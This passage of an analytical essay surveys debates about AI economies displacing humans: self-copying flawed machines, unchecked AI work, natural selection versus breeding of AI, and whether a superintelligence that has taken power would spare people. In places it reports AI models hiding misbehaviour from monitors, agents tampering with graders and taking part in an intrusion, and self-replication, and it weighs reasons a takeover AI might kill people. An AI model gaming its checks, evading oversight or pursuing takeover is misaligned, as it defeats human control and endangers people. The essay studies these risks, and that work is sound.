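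Finally, owners in the model can unplug machines but not redesign them. In the equilibrium with no consumption, machines and electricity both have a price of zero because nobody can turn them into anything a person would buy. A firm that wrote software with h = 1 could take a free machine and a unit of electricity and make a consumption good each period at no cost. Every other firm would want the same software. Redesign would therefore make this worst outcome unstable, although the redesigned machines could have new flaws. The theorem is best read as describing what happens when people have permanently lost the ability to build a machine that does what they want, an ability they still have, at least roughly.

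Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post about the paper, suggests other changes. The first is to let costs rise as production expands, which would make it harder to sustain machines that only copy themselves. This may help less than it seems to, because electricity per machine already gets scarcer in the model, and flawed machines only have to outgrow sound ones. The post also suggests a richer set of contracts between people and machines. A contract can't influence a machine whose software fixes what it makes, but it could influence the firm that sells it. Sellers would have a reason to look for flaws if they received part of their payment only after several generations of good performance.

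### Errors that don't average out

*An Economy of AI Agents*, a September 2025 survey by Hadfield and Koh, includes the result alongside a milder problem. AI assistants that shop for people will sometimes misjudge what those people want. In a large market, these mistakes don't distort prices if they are independent and average to zero. But if the assistants share a bias, for example towards one online marketplace, prices stop reflecting what people want. Hadfield and Koh suggest that AI in production could make such failures worse, and give Ely and Szentes's economy as the extreme case.

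Errors made when copying machines are more dangerous than errors in purchasing, because they can do damage without sharing a bias. Suppose half of copying errors raise h by 1% and half lower it by 1%. Machines with lower h leave fewer copies and disappear, while those with higher h become more common, so the population's average h rises even though the errors average out to zero.

A December 2025 revision of the survey leaves out Ely and Szentes but discusses institutions that their model lacks. Hadfield and Koh consider licences for AI agents in fields such as law and finance, a registry of agents much like the one Arbel and colleagues propose for A-corps, and records of what agents have done. Records would give buyers in the model more information than one noisy report. Averaging 100 reports on machines with the same software would usually reveal a 1% flaw that can't be detected from a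 single report. But agents may be able to erase or falsify their records, and the law rarely holds owners responsible for actions they couldn't have foreseen.

### Work that nobody checks

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) also argue that the danger comes from the limits of checking, but their argument doesn't require AI systems that copy themselves. They expect the cost of having AI do a task to keep falling, while the cost of checking the work stays tied to human time. They expect firms to then use AI whose work they can't afford to check, because the firms keep the profits while others bear part of the risk. Some of this work will meet its measured target without serving its purpose, such as code that passes every test but contains a hidden security hole.

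Catalini and colleagues write the resources lost to such work as a leak:

leak = (1 − alignment) × (1 − share of work checked) × work done by AI agents

Alignment is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the agents' work follows what people intended. The leak then reduces what is left for new capital:

growth in capital = output − human consumption − leak − depreciation

Suppose output is 100, people consume 60, and depreciation is 20. Agents do 50 units of work, firms check 80% of it, and alignment is 0.9. The leak is 1, which leaves 19 for new capital. If the agents' work then doubles to 100 units, firms can check only 40% of it, and alignment falls to 0.5, the leak rises to 30. Output would have to rise by 29 to keep consumption and new capital at their earlier levels.

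The outcome is stable if people invest enough in checking and alignment to keep the leak bounded. Output can then grow fast enough to cover the leak and still pay for much higher human consumption. If the leak grows faster than productivity, GDP may boom for a while, but people and new capital get less and less of it. Eventually the hidden failures surface together and the economy suddenly breaks down.

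Catalini and colleagues expect the checking of AI's work to get weaker unless someone acts. AI takes over the entry-level work that used to train future experts, and when today's experts correct AI systems, they produce the data that trains their replacements. Firms can use AI to check AI, but two systems with the same design are likely to miss the same mistakes.

They compare the leak to a predator that competes with people for the economy's surplus. The comparison is loose, because real predator populations shrink when prey becomes scarce, and the formula for the leak doesn't include this effect. One of their examples shows how firms can stop a leak. In 2021 the property company Zillow closed its house-buying business after losing heavily on houses that its pricing algorithm had overvalued. A leak lasts longer when the losses fall on other people or arrive years after the profits.

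The leak formula and Ely and Szentes's model differ mainly on small failures of checking. In the leak formula, halving the share of unchecked work halves the loss, so people can tolerate imperfect checking. In Ely and Szentes's model, any imperfection eventually leaves people with nothing, because flawed machines multiply. Whether checking must be perfect or only good therefore depends on whether unchecked systems can make more of themselves.

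Catalini and colleagues also ask whether the leak is a loss. Their measure of welfare includes the value of what AI agents consume, weighted by a number between 0 and 1. At 0, AI is a tool and the leak is pure waste. At 1, AI is humanity's successor, and a collapse of human consumption is acceptable if the agents gain enough from it. Duvenaud feared that others would make this same judgement about people living on an acre that could run digital minds.

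### Breeding or natural selection

Ely and Szentes borrow their idea of stability from biology, where natural selection needs only variation, inheritance, and differences in how many offspring each variant leaves. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applied natural selection to AI. He argued that competition between AI developers is already a form of it, and that it would give AI systems drives typical of evolved creatures, such as self-preservation and the pursuit of power and resources. Unlike Hendrycks's machines, which compete with people, Ely and Szentes's machines compete only with one another, and people lose because the machines that made goods for them are displaced.

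In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich replied that the traits selection produces depend on who does the selecting. Wild animals became selfish without anyone choosing which of them would reproduce, whereas people bred dogs to be docile. AI developers, customers and regulators mostly want obedient and helpful systems, so even ruthless competition between developers needn't produce selfish ones. Boudry and Friederich accept that Hendrycks would be right about AI systems that "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision.

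In April 2026, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher published a warning in *PNAS* about AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. Their paper, *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry), distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without anyone directing it. Tierra, a simulation in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, is a small example of an ecosystem. Parasitic programs appeared in it, followed by others that exploited the parasites.

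According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute that publicized the paper, AI could evolve much faster than life because it could pass on what it had learned and improve itself by design. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* reports that AI and people already draw on the same energy supply, and that AI that copied itself efficiently would eventually divert resources that people need to survive. Szathmáry compares the possible change to the major transitions in evolution. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight of these in nearly 4 billion years.

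Boudry replied in *PNAS* in July 2026 with a commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*, which condensed a longer point-by-point essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. Müller and colleagues had described the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents modify themselves, as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out that people chose the coding tests that determine which agents produce offspring. Müller and colleagues had also objected that breeders select animals for traits such as fur or milk, while developers select AI for intelligence, which makes it harder to control. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any person without becoming harder to control.

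The chess example is good evidence that skill doesn't automatically bring a desire for power. It is weaker evidence about agents that run companies, because they can spend money and rent computers, while a chess program can only move pieces on a board.

Müller and colleagues also disagree with Boudry about AI models that anyone can download and modify. They think the way these models develop looks more like ecology than breeding, because many people copy and change them, and some choose them for holding users' attention or evading filters. Boudry compares these people to the thousands of farmers who bred medieval crops. He argues that if someone breeds a harmful AI, the harm comes from that person's aims, as it does with addictive cigarettes. This view makes it easier to assign blame, but it wouldn't help people who had lost their income. A firm that chose its AI systems only for profit would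 be a breeder in Boudry's sense, and its systems could still leave those people with nothing.

### Breeders see only behaviour

Müller and colleagues' *Reply to Boudry* (2026) argues that breeding itself can go wrong, because as AI gets more complex, people will judge it only by its behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry grants in *What Does AI Want?* that this is probably true and carries some risk. He adds that breeders have always worked this way, choosing dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about their genes.

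Ely and Szentes's economy is a breeding programme of this kind, and it shows how one can fail. People decide which machines get electricity and reject every machine whose performance looks wrong, but the flawed machines spread because their performance looks normal. Dog breeders also decided how many offspring each animal left. A breeder who keeps one puppy from every litter gives larger litters no advantage. The buyers in the model can't do the same with machines, because they have only a noisy count of the copies each one makes.

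Some AI systems have already learned to satisfy a test without serving its purpose. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers penalized AI models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. The paper also cites a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI with about 1,200 agents. Much of what the agents did was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anyone who used those grades to choose which agents to copy would have chosen some of the wrong ones, although neither case is natural selection, because the agents left no descendants.

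Boudry doesn't expect feral AI to end the world, even if it appears. He points out that computer viruses and the defences against them have evolved together for decades without a catastrophe, and that parasites rarely kill off all their hosts. But parasites need hosts to survive. A machine economy that no longer depended on people would be more like a competitor for the same land, and competitors sometimes drive each other extinct. Boudry acknowledges one such case, the large animals that people wiped out in the late Pleistocene, but answers that feral AI would have to compete with tame AI as well as with people.

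### When helping people pays

Lo and Zhao model how much AI's dependence on people protects people. They compare lineages of AI, which are groups of systems that share the same software and infrastructure. Helpful copies use some of their resources on people, while self-directed copies use everything to multiply. In ordinary times the self-directed copies grow faster. But all copies in a lineage can fail at once, and people then help to restore them. If people restore mainly the helpful ones, helping people acts as insurance against such failures.

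For example, suppose that in an ordinary year self-directed copies multiply by 1.5 and helpful ones by 1.3. In one year out of ten, on average, a shared fault stops every copy, and people restart only the helpful ones. A lineage with no helpful copies dies out the first time this happens. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run is made up of about 75% helpful copies. If a quarter of the self-directed copies also came back after each failure, the best share of helpful copies would fall to 45%. If half of them came back, it would fall to zero.

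The self-directed copies might restart themselves, or people might restart them by mistake. Lo and Zhao find that either can eliminate the advantage of helping, and they expect both problems to get worse. Lineages that learn to repair themselves need less insurance, and a growing number of copies must share limited human help. People also have little reason to work out which systems deserve restoring, since everyone benefits from that work even if they don't contribute.

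A lineage that is partly helpful may also not help people enough for them to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that self-directed AI harms people and that the harm grows with the amount of AI per person. Selection can then favour AI that gives some help while the human population still dies out. In their model, the population can't die out if AI depends entirely on people for repairs, because a shrinking population leaves more AI broken and so reduces the harm. The model therefore partly supports the writer Samuel Butler's 1863 suggestion that machines would treat people kindly because they needed them. Strict control isn't a simple substitute for dependence, because weak penalties don't deter self-directed behaviour, while evading inspectors becomes more rewarding than complying if penalties are too strong.

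### How to tell the difference in practice

Biologists call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, as Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* explains. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most of them choose their own mates. AI could also end up somewhere in between. In a July 2026 letter to *PNAS*, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, name five properties that regulators should check. They correspond to the rows of this table, which shows what each would look like under breeding and under natural selection:

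| What to check | Breeding | Natural selection |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts new copies | A developer or customer | The AI agents themselves |
| What copies inherit | A version that people approved | Prompts, memories and tools that earlier copies changed |
| Where changes come from | Developers, who test them first | Agents that rewrite themselves as they run |
| What decides which copies last | Tests that people set and can revise | Income, popularity or success at avoiding removal |
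| What copies can reach | A closed test environment | Websites, rented computers and robots |

Most commercial AI still belongs in the middle column on the first row, but its place on the second and third rows is less clear. Rana and Singh mention a system that revises its own prompts, skills and memory during a continuous run. On the first row, Müller and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions and broke into other computers to do so. They say this ability didn't itself evolve but could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

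The fourth row is the hardest to judge in an economy. A firm may drop whichever systems earn the least without knowing why the others earn more. In that case, people set the test without choosing the traits that pass it. A practical check would be to ask whether the people paying for the variants that are becoming more common would still want them after inspecting them closely. If they wouldn't, people no longer control which traits are selected, even though they still approve every copy.

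Rana and Singh would require developers to keep records of each system's ancestry, including its prompts, memory and tools. They would also prohibit AI agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision. Müller and colleagues want complete, centralized human control over AI reproduction. Boudry distrusts their appeal to the precautionary principle, which he blames for harmful delays to nuclear power and vaccines, but he supports their proposed ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The ban would not cover the machines Ely and Szentes describe, which multiply because firms keep buying them.

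## Whether a negligible cost would still be removed

In step 6 of the outline, support for people keeps shrinking until it is too little for them to survive. Many people find this the hardest step to believe. A machine economy big enough to have no use for people could feed them all with a tiny fraction of its output, and hardly anyone, however selfish, goes to much trouble to save so little.

### Seventy-seven dollars

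In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that the abundance of resources in the solar system is no reason to expect a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than any human, to leave Earth alone. He imagines such an AI surrounding the Sun with solar collectors. Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output, so the AI would give up that share of the energy if it left a hole for Earth's sunlight. The same share of the businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune, then about $170 billion, is $77. Yudkowsky argues that the AI wouldn't leave the hole just because the loss is small, as Arnault wouldn't send someone $77 just because he can afford it.

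Yudkowsky grants that Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie, but argues that this would depend almost entirely on his wanting the cookie and very little on his having $170 billion. Random generosity wouldn't help much either, because Arnault could fund only about two billion causes at $77 each, and there are far more possible causes than that. Yudkowsky also doesn't expect people to buy their sunlight, since comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that anything they sell would be worth as much as the light.

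People could live on much less than all of Earth's sunlight. This table puts three possible allowances on the same scale, for eight billion people:

| What the AI leaves for people | Power | Equivalent share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The energy in their food | 800 billion watts | Less than a twentieth of a cent |
| The solar power their cropland could yield | 160 trillion watts | About 7 cents |
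| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 174,000 trillion watts | $77 |

*To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on the website for a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, considers the one of these that would use the least energy. It also concludes that a superintelligence would spare the 800 gigawatts only if it cared enough about the outcome or its consequences. The indifferent planner with 100 units of energy would likewise have given people nothing if supporting them took any energy at all.

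The argument needs at least one AI that wants all the sunlight, and Yudkowsky expects competition between developers to produce one. If a company built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, it would call that AI a failure and build another. He also doubts that an AI that aims only for "enough" would stay harmless, because it might build a successor that maximizes, which would also meet the original AI's target. A designer could try to prevent this by limiting what successors may take. Yudkowsky's conclusion also requires that nobody else be both able and willing to stop the greedy AI.

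### Sparing people and removing them

An agent with no reason to spare people may still leave them alone, because an indifferent agent removes people only when the gain exceeds the effort. Most homeowners have no particular wish to protect the spiders in their attic, but they leave the spiders there because clearing them out would take an afternoon and gain nothing. A homeowner who converts the attic into a bedroom does clear them out, because the new room is worth the effort.

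Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* gives two ways an AI could gain from killing people. Living things contain energy that it could use to grow a little faster. People might also build a rival superintelligence, and Soares thinks it would be easier to take them apart than to watch them closely enough to stop them. Neither reason involves malice, and the second would apply even if people used no resources.

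Paul Christiano, whose 2019 story of humanity's end was an early version of this one, replied with a guess that killing everyone would raise an AI's total resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. Nearly all of that gain would come from not having to keep Earth livable during a burst of construction. The energy in the biosphere is negligible by comparison. The researcher Carl Shulman added that an AI society could support several superintelligent guards for each person, since running them would not take much more energy than the person's own metabolism.

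The gain in sunlight is too small to matter much to the decision. Suppose an AI thinks that attacking humanity carries a one in two billion chance of losing everything it has. The expected loss is about as large as the value of all the sunlight it would gain. If it thinks that leaving people alone carries a slightly higher chance of the same loss, it should attack, even though it doesn't need the light. Whether it would remove people then depends on which course is safer, and we can't learn that from the Dyson shell comparison.

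### Falling behind a rival

Competitive pressure could end support for people even if no agent decided to remove them. A simple growth model, meant only as an illustration, gives an idea of how long that would take.

Suppose two economies would each grow at a continuous rate of 30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate, if they reinvested everything. One of them always spends a share s of its income on people, which lowers its growth rate to 0.30 × (1 − s). After t years, its size relative to its rival is:

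e^(−0.30 × s × t)

It falls to half the rival's size when t = ln 2 / (0.30 × s).

| Share of income spent on people | Years until it is half the rival's size | Size relative to the rival after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23 | 5% |
| 1% | 231 | 74% |
| 4.5 parts in 10 billion | 5 billion | Smaller by one part in 74 million |

The Sun has about five billion years left before it swells into a red giant, but growth at 30% would end much sooner. If energy use rose in step with output, an economy starting from today's 20 trillion watts would need the Sun's entire output after about a century. Further growth would then depend on reaching other stars, which nobody can do at an exponential rate for long. The last column is therefore more informative than the middle one. A century is long enough for a 10% burden to ruin a competitor, but sparing Earth's sunlight would make no practical difference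 in that time.

A fixed share is also a strange way to describe upkeep. After 23 years, the people in the top row would be about 500 times as rich as when they started. They could give up almost all of that income and remain comfortable, so they needn't let their economy fall behind. If they receive a fixed amount instead, and s is its share of income at the start, the relative size is:

(1 − s) + s × e^(−0.30 × t)

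This ratio never falls below 1 − s. An economy that begins by spending 10% of its income on people ends up at 90% of its rival's size, and so reaches any given size about four months later. This is consistent with Ely and Szentes's result that flawed machines win with any advantage, however small, because their theorem allows unlimited time and an advantage that never stops compounding.

So ordinary economic growth exerts very little pressure to remove a small, fixed cost. The model leaves out several things that could exert more. One is scarcity, which could turn a fixed amount of food back into a fixed share of income. Another is conflict, in which a slightly larger army might decide the outcome, so a country that is one part in 74 million smaller than its neighbour may lose a war to it even though it will not lose in the marketplace. The model also assumes that each economy grows only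 from its own savings, whereas a real rival could seize what the other has.

### What removal would cost

In the forum discussion of *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, one reader argued that Yudkowsky had considered how easily an AI could kill people, but not whether it would gain enough to justify doing so. The United States could easily occupy Costa Rica, the reader wrote, but that doesn't make it rational. People would resist, and laws and norms would stand in the way. An AI that preyed on weaker parties would also frighten other AIs, who might refuse to deal with it or act against it first.

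Even a small cost of removing humans could outweigh the benefit. If all of Earth's sunlight is worth $77 to an AI with $170 billion, then the AI loses by taking it if doing so costs $78. The small stakes therefore weaken the argument for removal as much as they support it.

Other readers replied that removing people might be practically no trouble. A sufficiently advanced AI could release an engineered disease that spread everywhere before anyone noticed symptoms, leaving nobody a chance to resist. The reader who had raised the Costa Rica example doubted that the rest of the world would stay unchanged while one AI developed such an advantage, because earlier technologies would already have changed people's defences and many actors would have the new technology at once. They disagreed about how suddenly AI will advance. The difficulty of removing people protects them much better if AI power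 is spread among many cautious parties than if one party pulls far ahead.

Another reader of *The Sun is big* imagined an economy in which many AIs produce everything while people live on dividends and taxes. The AIs could all agree to switch to a system that pays people nothing, and none would need to fear the others' disapproval because all would be party to the agreement. The reader thought superintelligent negotiators could easily arrange this. The reply was that many AIs would not be superintelligent, because companies save computing power by using systems no smarter than the job requires. That would make a secret agreement harder to reach, although a few powerful AIs might not need the others' consent.

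Resistance could also make the outcome worse. Levin, in a forum post about how many people an AI takeover would kill, finds it implausible that billions would die passively while industry expanded around them, because they would fight back. For that to happen, an AI would have to disempower people almost instantly, and care about them just enough to avoid killing them at that stage but too little to avoid killing billions later. Levin therefore expects either relatively few deaths or complete extinction. If that is right, people's ability to fight helps deter an attack, but it gives the attacker a reason to kill everyone once an attack begins.

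### Caring a little

Yudkowsky's conclusion would also fail if AI cared about people slightly, and Christiano thinks it might well. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and societies spend far more than that on causes such as preserving landscapes and honouring gods that most of their members don't believe in. People also spend more than a millionth of what they have on the interests of weaker creatures. Because AI systems learn from what people write and developers train them to act kindly, Christiano sees little reason to be confident that AI would be a million times less kind than we are.

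Arnault is an awkward example for Yudkowsky. A reader of *The Sun is big* estimated that Arnault had given about $100 million to charity, or less than 0.1% of his wealth. That is more than a million times the share of its resources that an AI would give up by leaving Earth its sunlight. Yudkowsky can answer that Arnault chose the causes. Another reader imagined a future AI giving this answer, asking why it should set aside an Earth for people when every earlier generation of AI would like one too, and when people did nothing comparable for the Neanderthals. A fair response is that people already live on Earth, so the AI can't avoid deciding whether to let them keep their home, which is different from deciding whether to grant a stranger's wish.

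Soares objects that an AI could care about a weaker creature's preferences in many ways, and he thinks most of them would go badly for us. An AI might grant people's wishes without helping them foresee the results, as if it let teenagers commit permanently to whatever they believed at 15. It might also change people into something it liked better. Christiano replied that when a creature plainly hates the help on offer, a normal helper tries something else, and that this takes no deep philosophy. He seems right about normal helpers, but the dispute is about whether an AI would be one. Human behaviour is mixed evidence, since people do spend money on protecting animals, though far less than they spend on eating them.

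An AI that cares slightly about people may still spend nothing on them. One planner in the energy example placed a slight value on giving people energy and still gave them none. As one reader suggested, an AI might be willing to pay $1 for your survival but let you die because air and food had become manufactured goods that cost more. Slight care reliably protects people only if the AI places a very high value on the first bit of food and energy they receive.

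Ryan Greenblatt tried to put numbers on all this in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, written for an AI safety research group. He considers a world in which misaligned AI has already taken all power. He thinks it about 85% likely that such AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. It might care about them itself, or expect others, such as aliens it might one day meet, to reward it for sparing them. He sees about a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, for any of three reasons:

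- The AI is impatient, so even a short delay seems very expensive to it.
- Several AIs are racing one another and can't agree to slow down.
- The AI never gets round to it, much as large organizations neglect tiny goals unrelated to their main work.

Together these figures give roughly a 70% chance that AI would care slightly about humans and that this would be enough to spare them. After adding other causes of death, such as violence during the takeover, Greenblatt estimates that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average and have about a one in four chance of causing extinction. A reader of his notes put the chance of AI caring even a little at no more than 10–15%, mostly because it might hope to deal with aliens. Nobody has data that could settle this, and Greenblatt calls the topic very speculative.

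His estimates also don't transfer directly to the economic argument, because his definition of takeover excludes AIs that acquire power by paying people for it and mostly keeping their agreements. AI in that slower scenario may be more obedient than the AI he has in mind, which should make extinction less likely. But his main worry about a race, that no competitor can slow down without falling behind, applies to obedient AI as well.

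### Settlers who wait

If competition lasted long enough, it might eliminate even a small motive. In 2012, Shulman tested this idea with a thought experiment in which two civilizations begin to settle an empty universe at the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with happy people, and the Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. One might expect the Locusts to take nearly everything, because they put no resources into happiness.

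Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would do almost exactly as well as the Locusts. They can also spread at full speed, and wait to create happy lives until they have claimed the most distant galaxies within reach. Until then, their altruism only requires their probes to carry extra instructions. A self-copying probe already needs an enormous store of technical knowledge, so Shulman supposed that the additional instructions might slow it by one part in a trillion. While the Locusts travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall about a hundredth of a light-year behind. Random events such as collisions with meteorites would affect the outcome far more.

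Even a tiny disadvantage would be fatal if the race to settle space never ended, but it ends after some billions of light-years because the expansion of the universe carries more distant galaxies out of reach. The five billion years in the growth model matter so little for the same reason. Shulman also expected error-correcting codes to preserve the settlers' goals much better than biological reproduction preserves genes.

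Hanson agreed that the strategy could work, but noted that it takes a lot of foresight and self-control. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, a forum post about which values would spread through space, adds that some values slow a civilization down. Settlers who refuse to directly cause something like pollution in space will probably expand less than settlers who want expansion for its own sake. The Eudaimonians, who postpone everything they care about, do well because they have no scruples about how they spread.

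A civilization can delay creating happy lives for a billion years without harming anyone who exists, but it can't delay feeding the people it already has. The closest equivalent to delay for living people would be to scan everybody's brain, let their bodies die and revive them on computers later. Greenblatt thinks this might use around a trillionth of long-run resources, compared with up to a billionth for preserving Earth. Many people would regard it as being killed. Shulman's case is therefore a good reason to think that kindness could survive competition over cosmic distances, but a much weaker reason to think that the present population would.

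### The expensive early years

An AI that captured all of the Sun's energy would give up only a tiny fraction of it by leaving Earth its sunlight. Before it can do that, though, all its factories would be on Earth, where people's needs would compete directly with its growth.

Heat is probably the clearest example. People now use about 20 trillion watts, and Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. If energy use on Earth grew by 30% a year, and the energy came from fusion or from collectors in space, the waste heat would equal the absorbed sunlight after about 29 years. That would warm the planet by roughly 50°C, even if no one wanted people dead or wanted their land. Christiano considers this sort of damage more important and more plausible than a Dyson shell. Greenblatt also lists boiling oceans among the possible by-products of rapid industrial growth.

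To keep people alive, industry would have to move into space before it overheated the Earth, or build shelters for them. Redwood Research's notes estimate that this would probably delay industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. A month is negligible over billions of years of expansion, which is where the figure of a billionth comes from.

A month's delay could matter a great deal to an AI that is racing another. If both economies grew 30% a year, the delay would leave the slower one about 2.5% smaller than its rival. If both doubled every month, the slower one would be half its rival's size and perhaps defenceless. Christiano makes the same point about a delay of a few days, which makes almost no difference to AI society as a whole in the long run but can decide which AI gets the largest share. He thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely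 reason for people to die after a takeover.

*The Sun is big* therefore emphasizes the wrong thing. By the time anyone could build a Dyson shell, people would already have survived the dangerous period or died in it.

*On Eating the Sun*, an essay that predicts machines will convert most of the Sun into computers and fuel within 10,000 years, draws a similar distinction between competition and coordination. When many agents compete, each has a strong incentive to build machines quickly, because more machines give it an advantage. A single authority, or a group of agents that all coordinate, can be more careful about steps that are hard to reverse. The essay predicts that the Sun will be converted in either case. Coordination would remove the hurry, but it would help people only if those who coordinated wanted to keep them.

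### The neighbour who wants the plot

Wiblin and Duvenaud's exchange about reserving land for people, in the 80,000 Hours interview, shows the same difference between a society's costs and a competitor's. Wiblin thought that setting aside even half of the Earth's surface would be a negligible cost, while Duvenaud was thinking of the neighbour who wants the next plot. One acre is about one part in 37 billion of the Earth's land, but a neighbour who also owns one acre would double their holding by taking it. A civilization that voted on whether to spare the acre would hardly notice the cost, but it may never hold such a vote. Unless somebody has the power to refuse on everyone's behalf, what happens to the acre depends on whoever gains most from it.

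Duvenaud concluded that the only stable good outcomes involve strong global coordination, which seems too sweeping. An ordinary state can protect a plot of land from a neighbour, as states do now, and the growth model suggests that a state could pay a small, fixed cost for centuries without falling noticeably behind. Neither requires a world government, and people could survive in some countries even if others did not spare their populations.

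Two dangers cross borders. Waste heat from one country's industry would warm all the others, so a reserve for humans couldn't keep it out. And a state that exceeded safe limits could conquer one that stayed within them, if a few months' lead was enough. People would need an agreement that bound every power able to overheat the planet or win such a race. It could be fairly short, since a cap on the heat that industry releases on Earth, a protected share of land and sunlight, and a ban on seizing either would cover most of the dangers the argument raises.

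Some of these terms would be easy to monitor. Satellites can measure the planet's temperature and heat output, and nobody could hide a Dyson shell. Punishing a violator is harder, particularly one that has grown stronger since it signed. Wiblin suggested that the parties could build a powerful AI to enforce the division of resources, and that each could inspect it beforehand to confirm that it would do so. It could hold the parties to their agreement even after one had become much more powerful than the others, which no treaty organization has been able to guarantee.

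That proposal depends on solving alignment. Yudkowsky fears a world in which nobody knows how to make an AI reliably pursue a chosen goal, so nobody could build a trustworthy enforcer. He favours a treaty that stops the development of superintelligence everywhere, which human inspectors and governments would have to enforce while they still could. An enforcer would at least be possible in Duvenaud's world, where AIs do follow instructions, but because it would be permanent, a mistake in its instructions could be permanent too. Duvenaud warned that badly designed global coordination could lock people into a terrible outcome.

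Both proposals also have a deadline, because Duvenaud's worry about fading human influence applies to them too. If machines become good at reaching agreements while people still have influence, people can insist on a clause about land, heat and sunlight. If they do so only afterwards, an agreement may still prevent a ruinous race among the machines, but the parties won't need people's consent.
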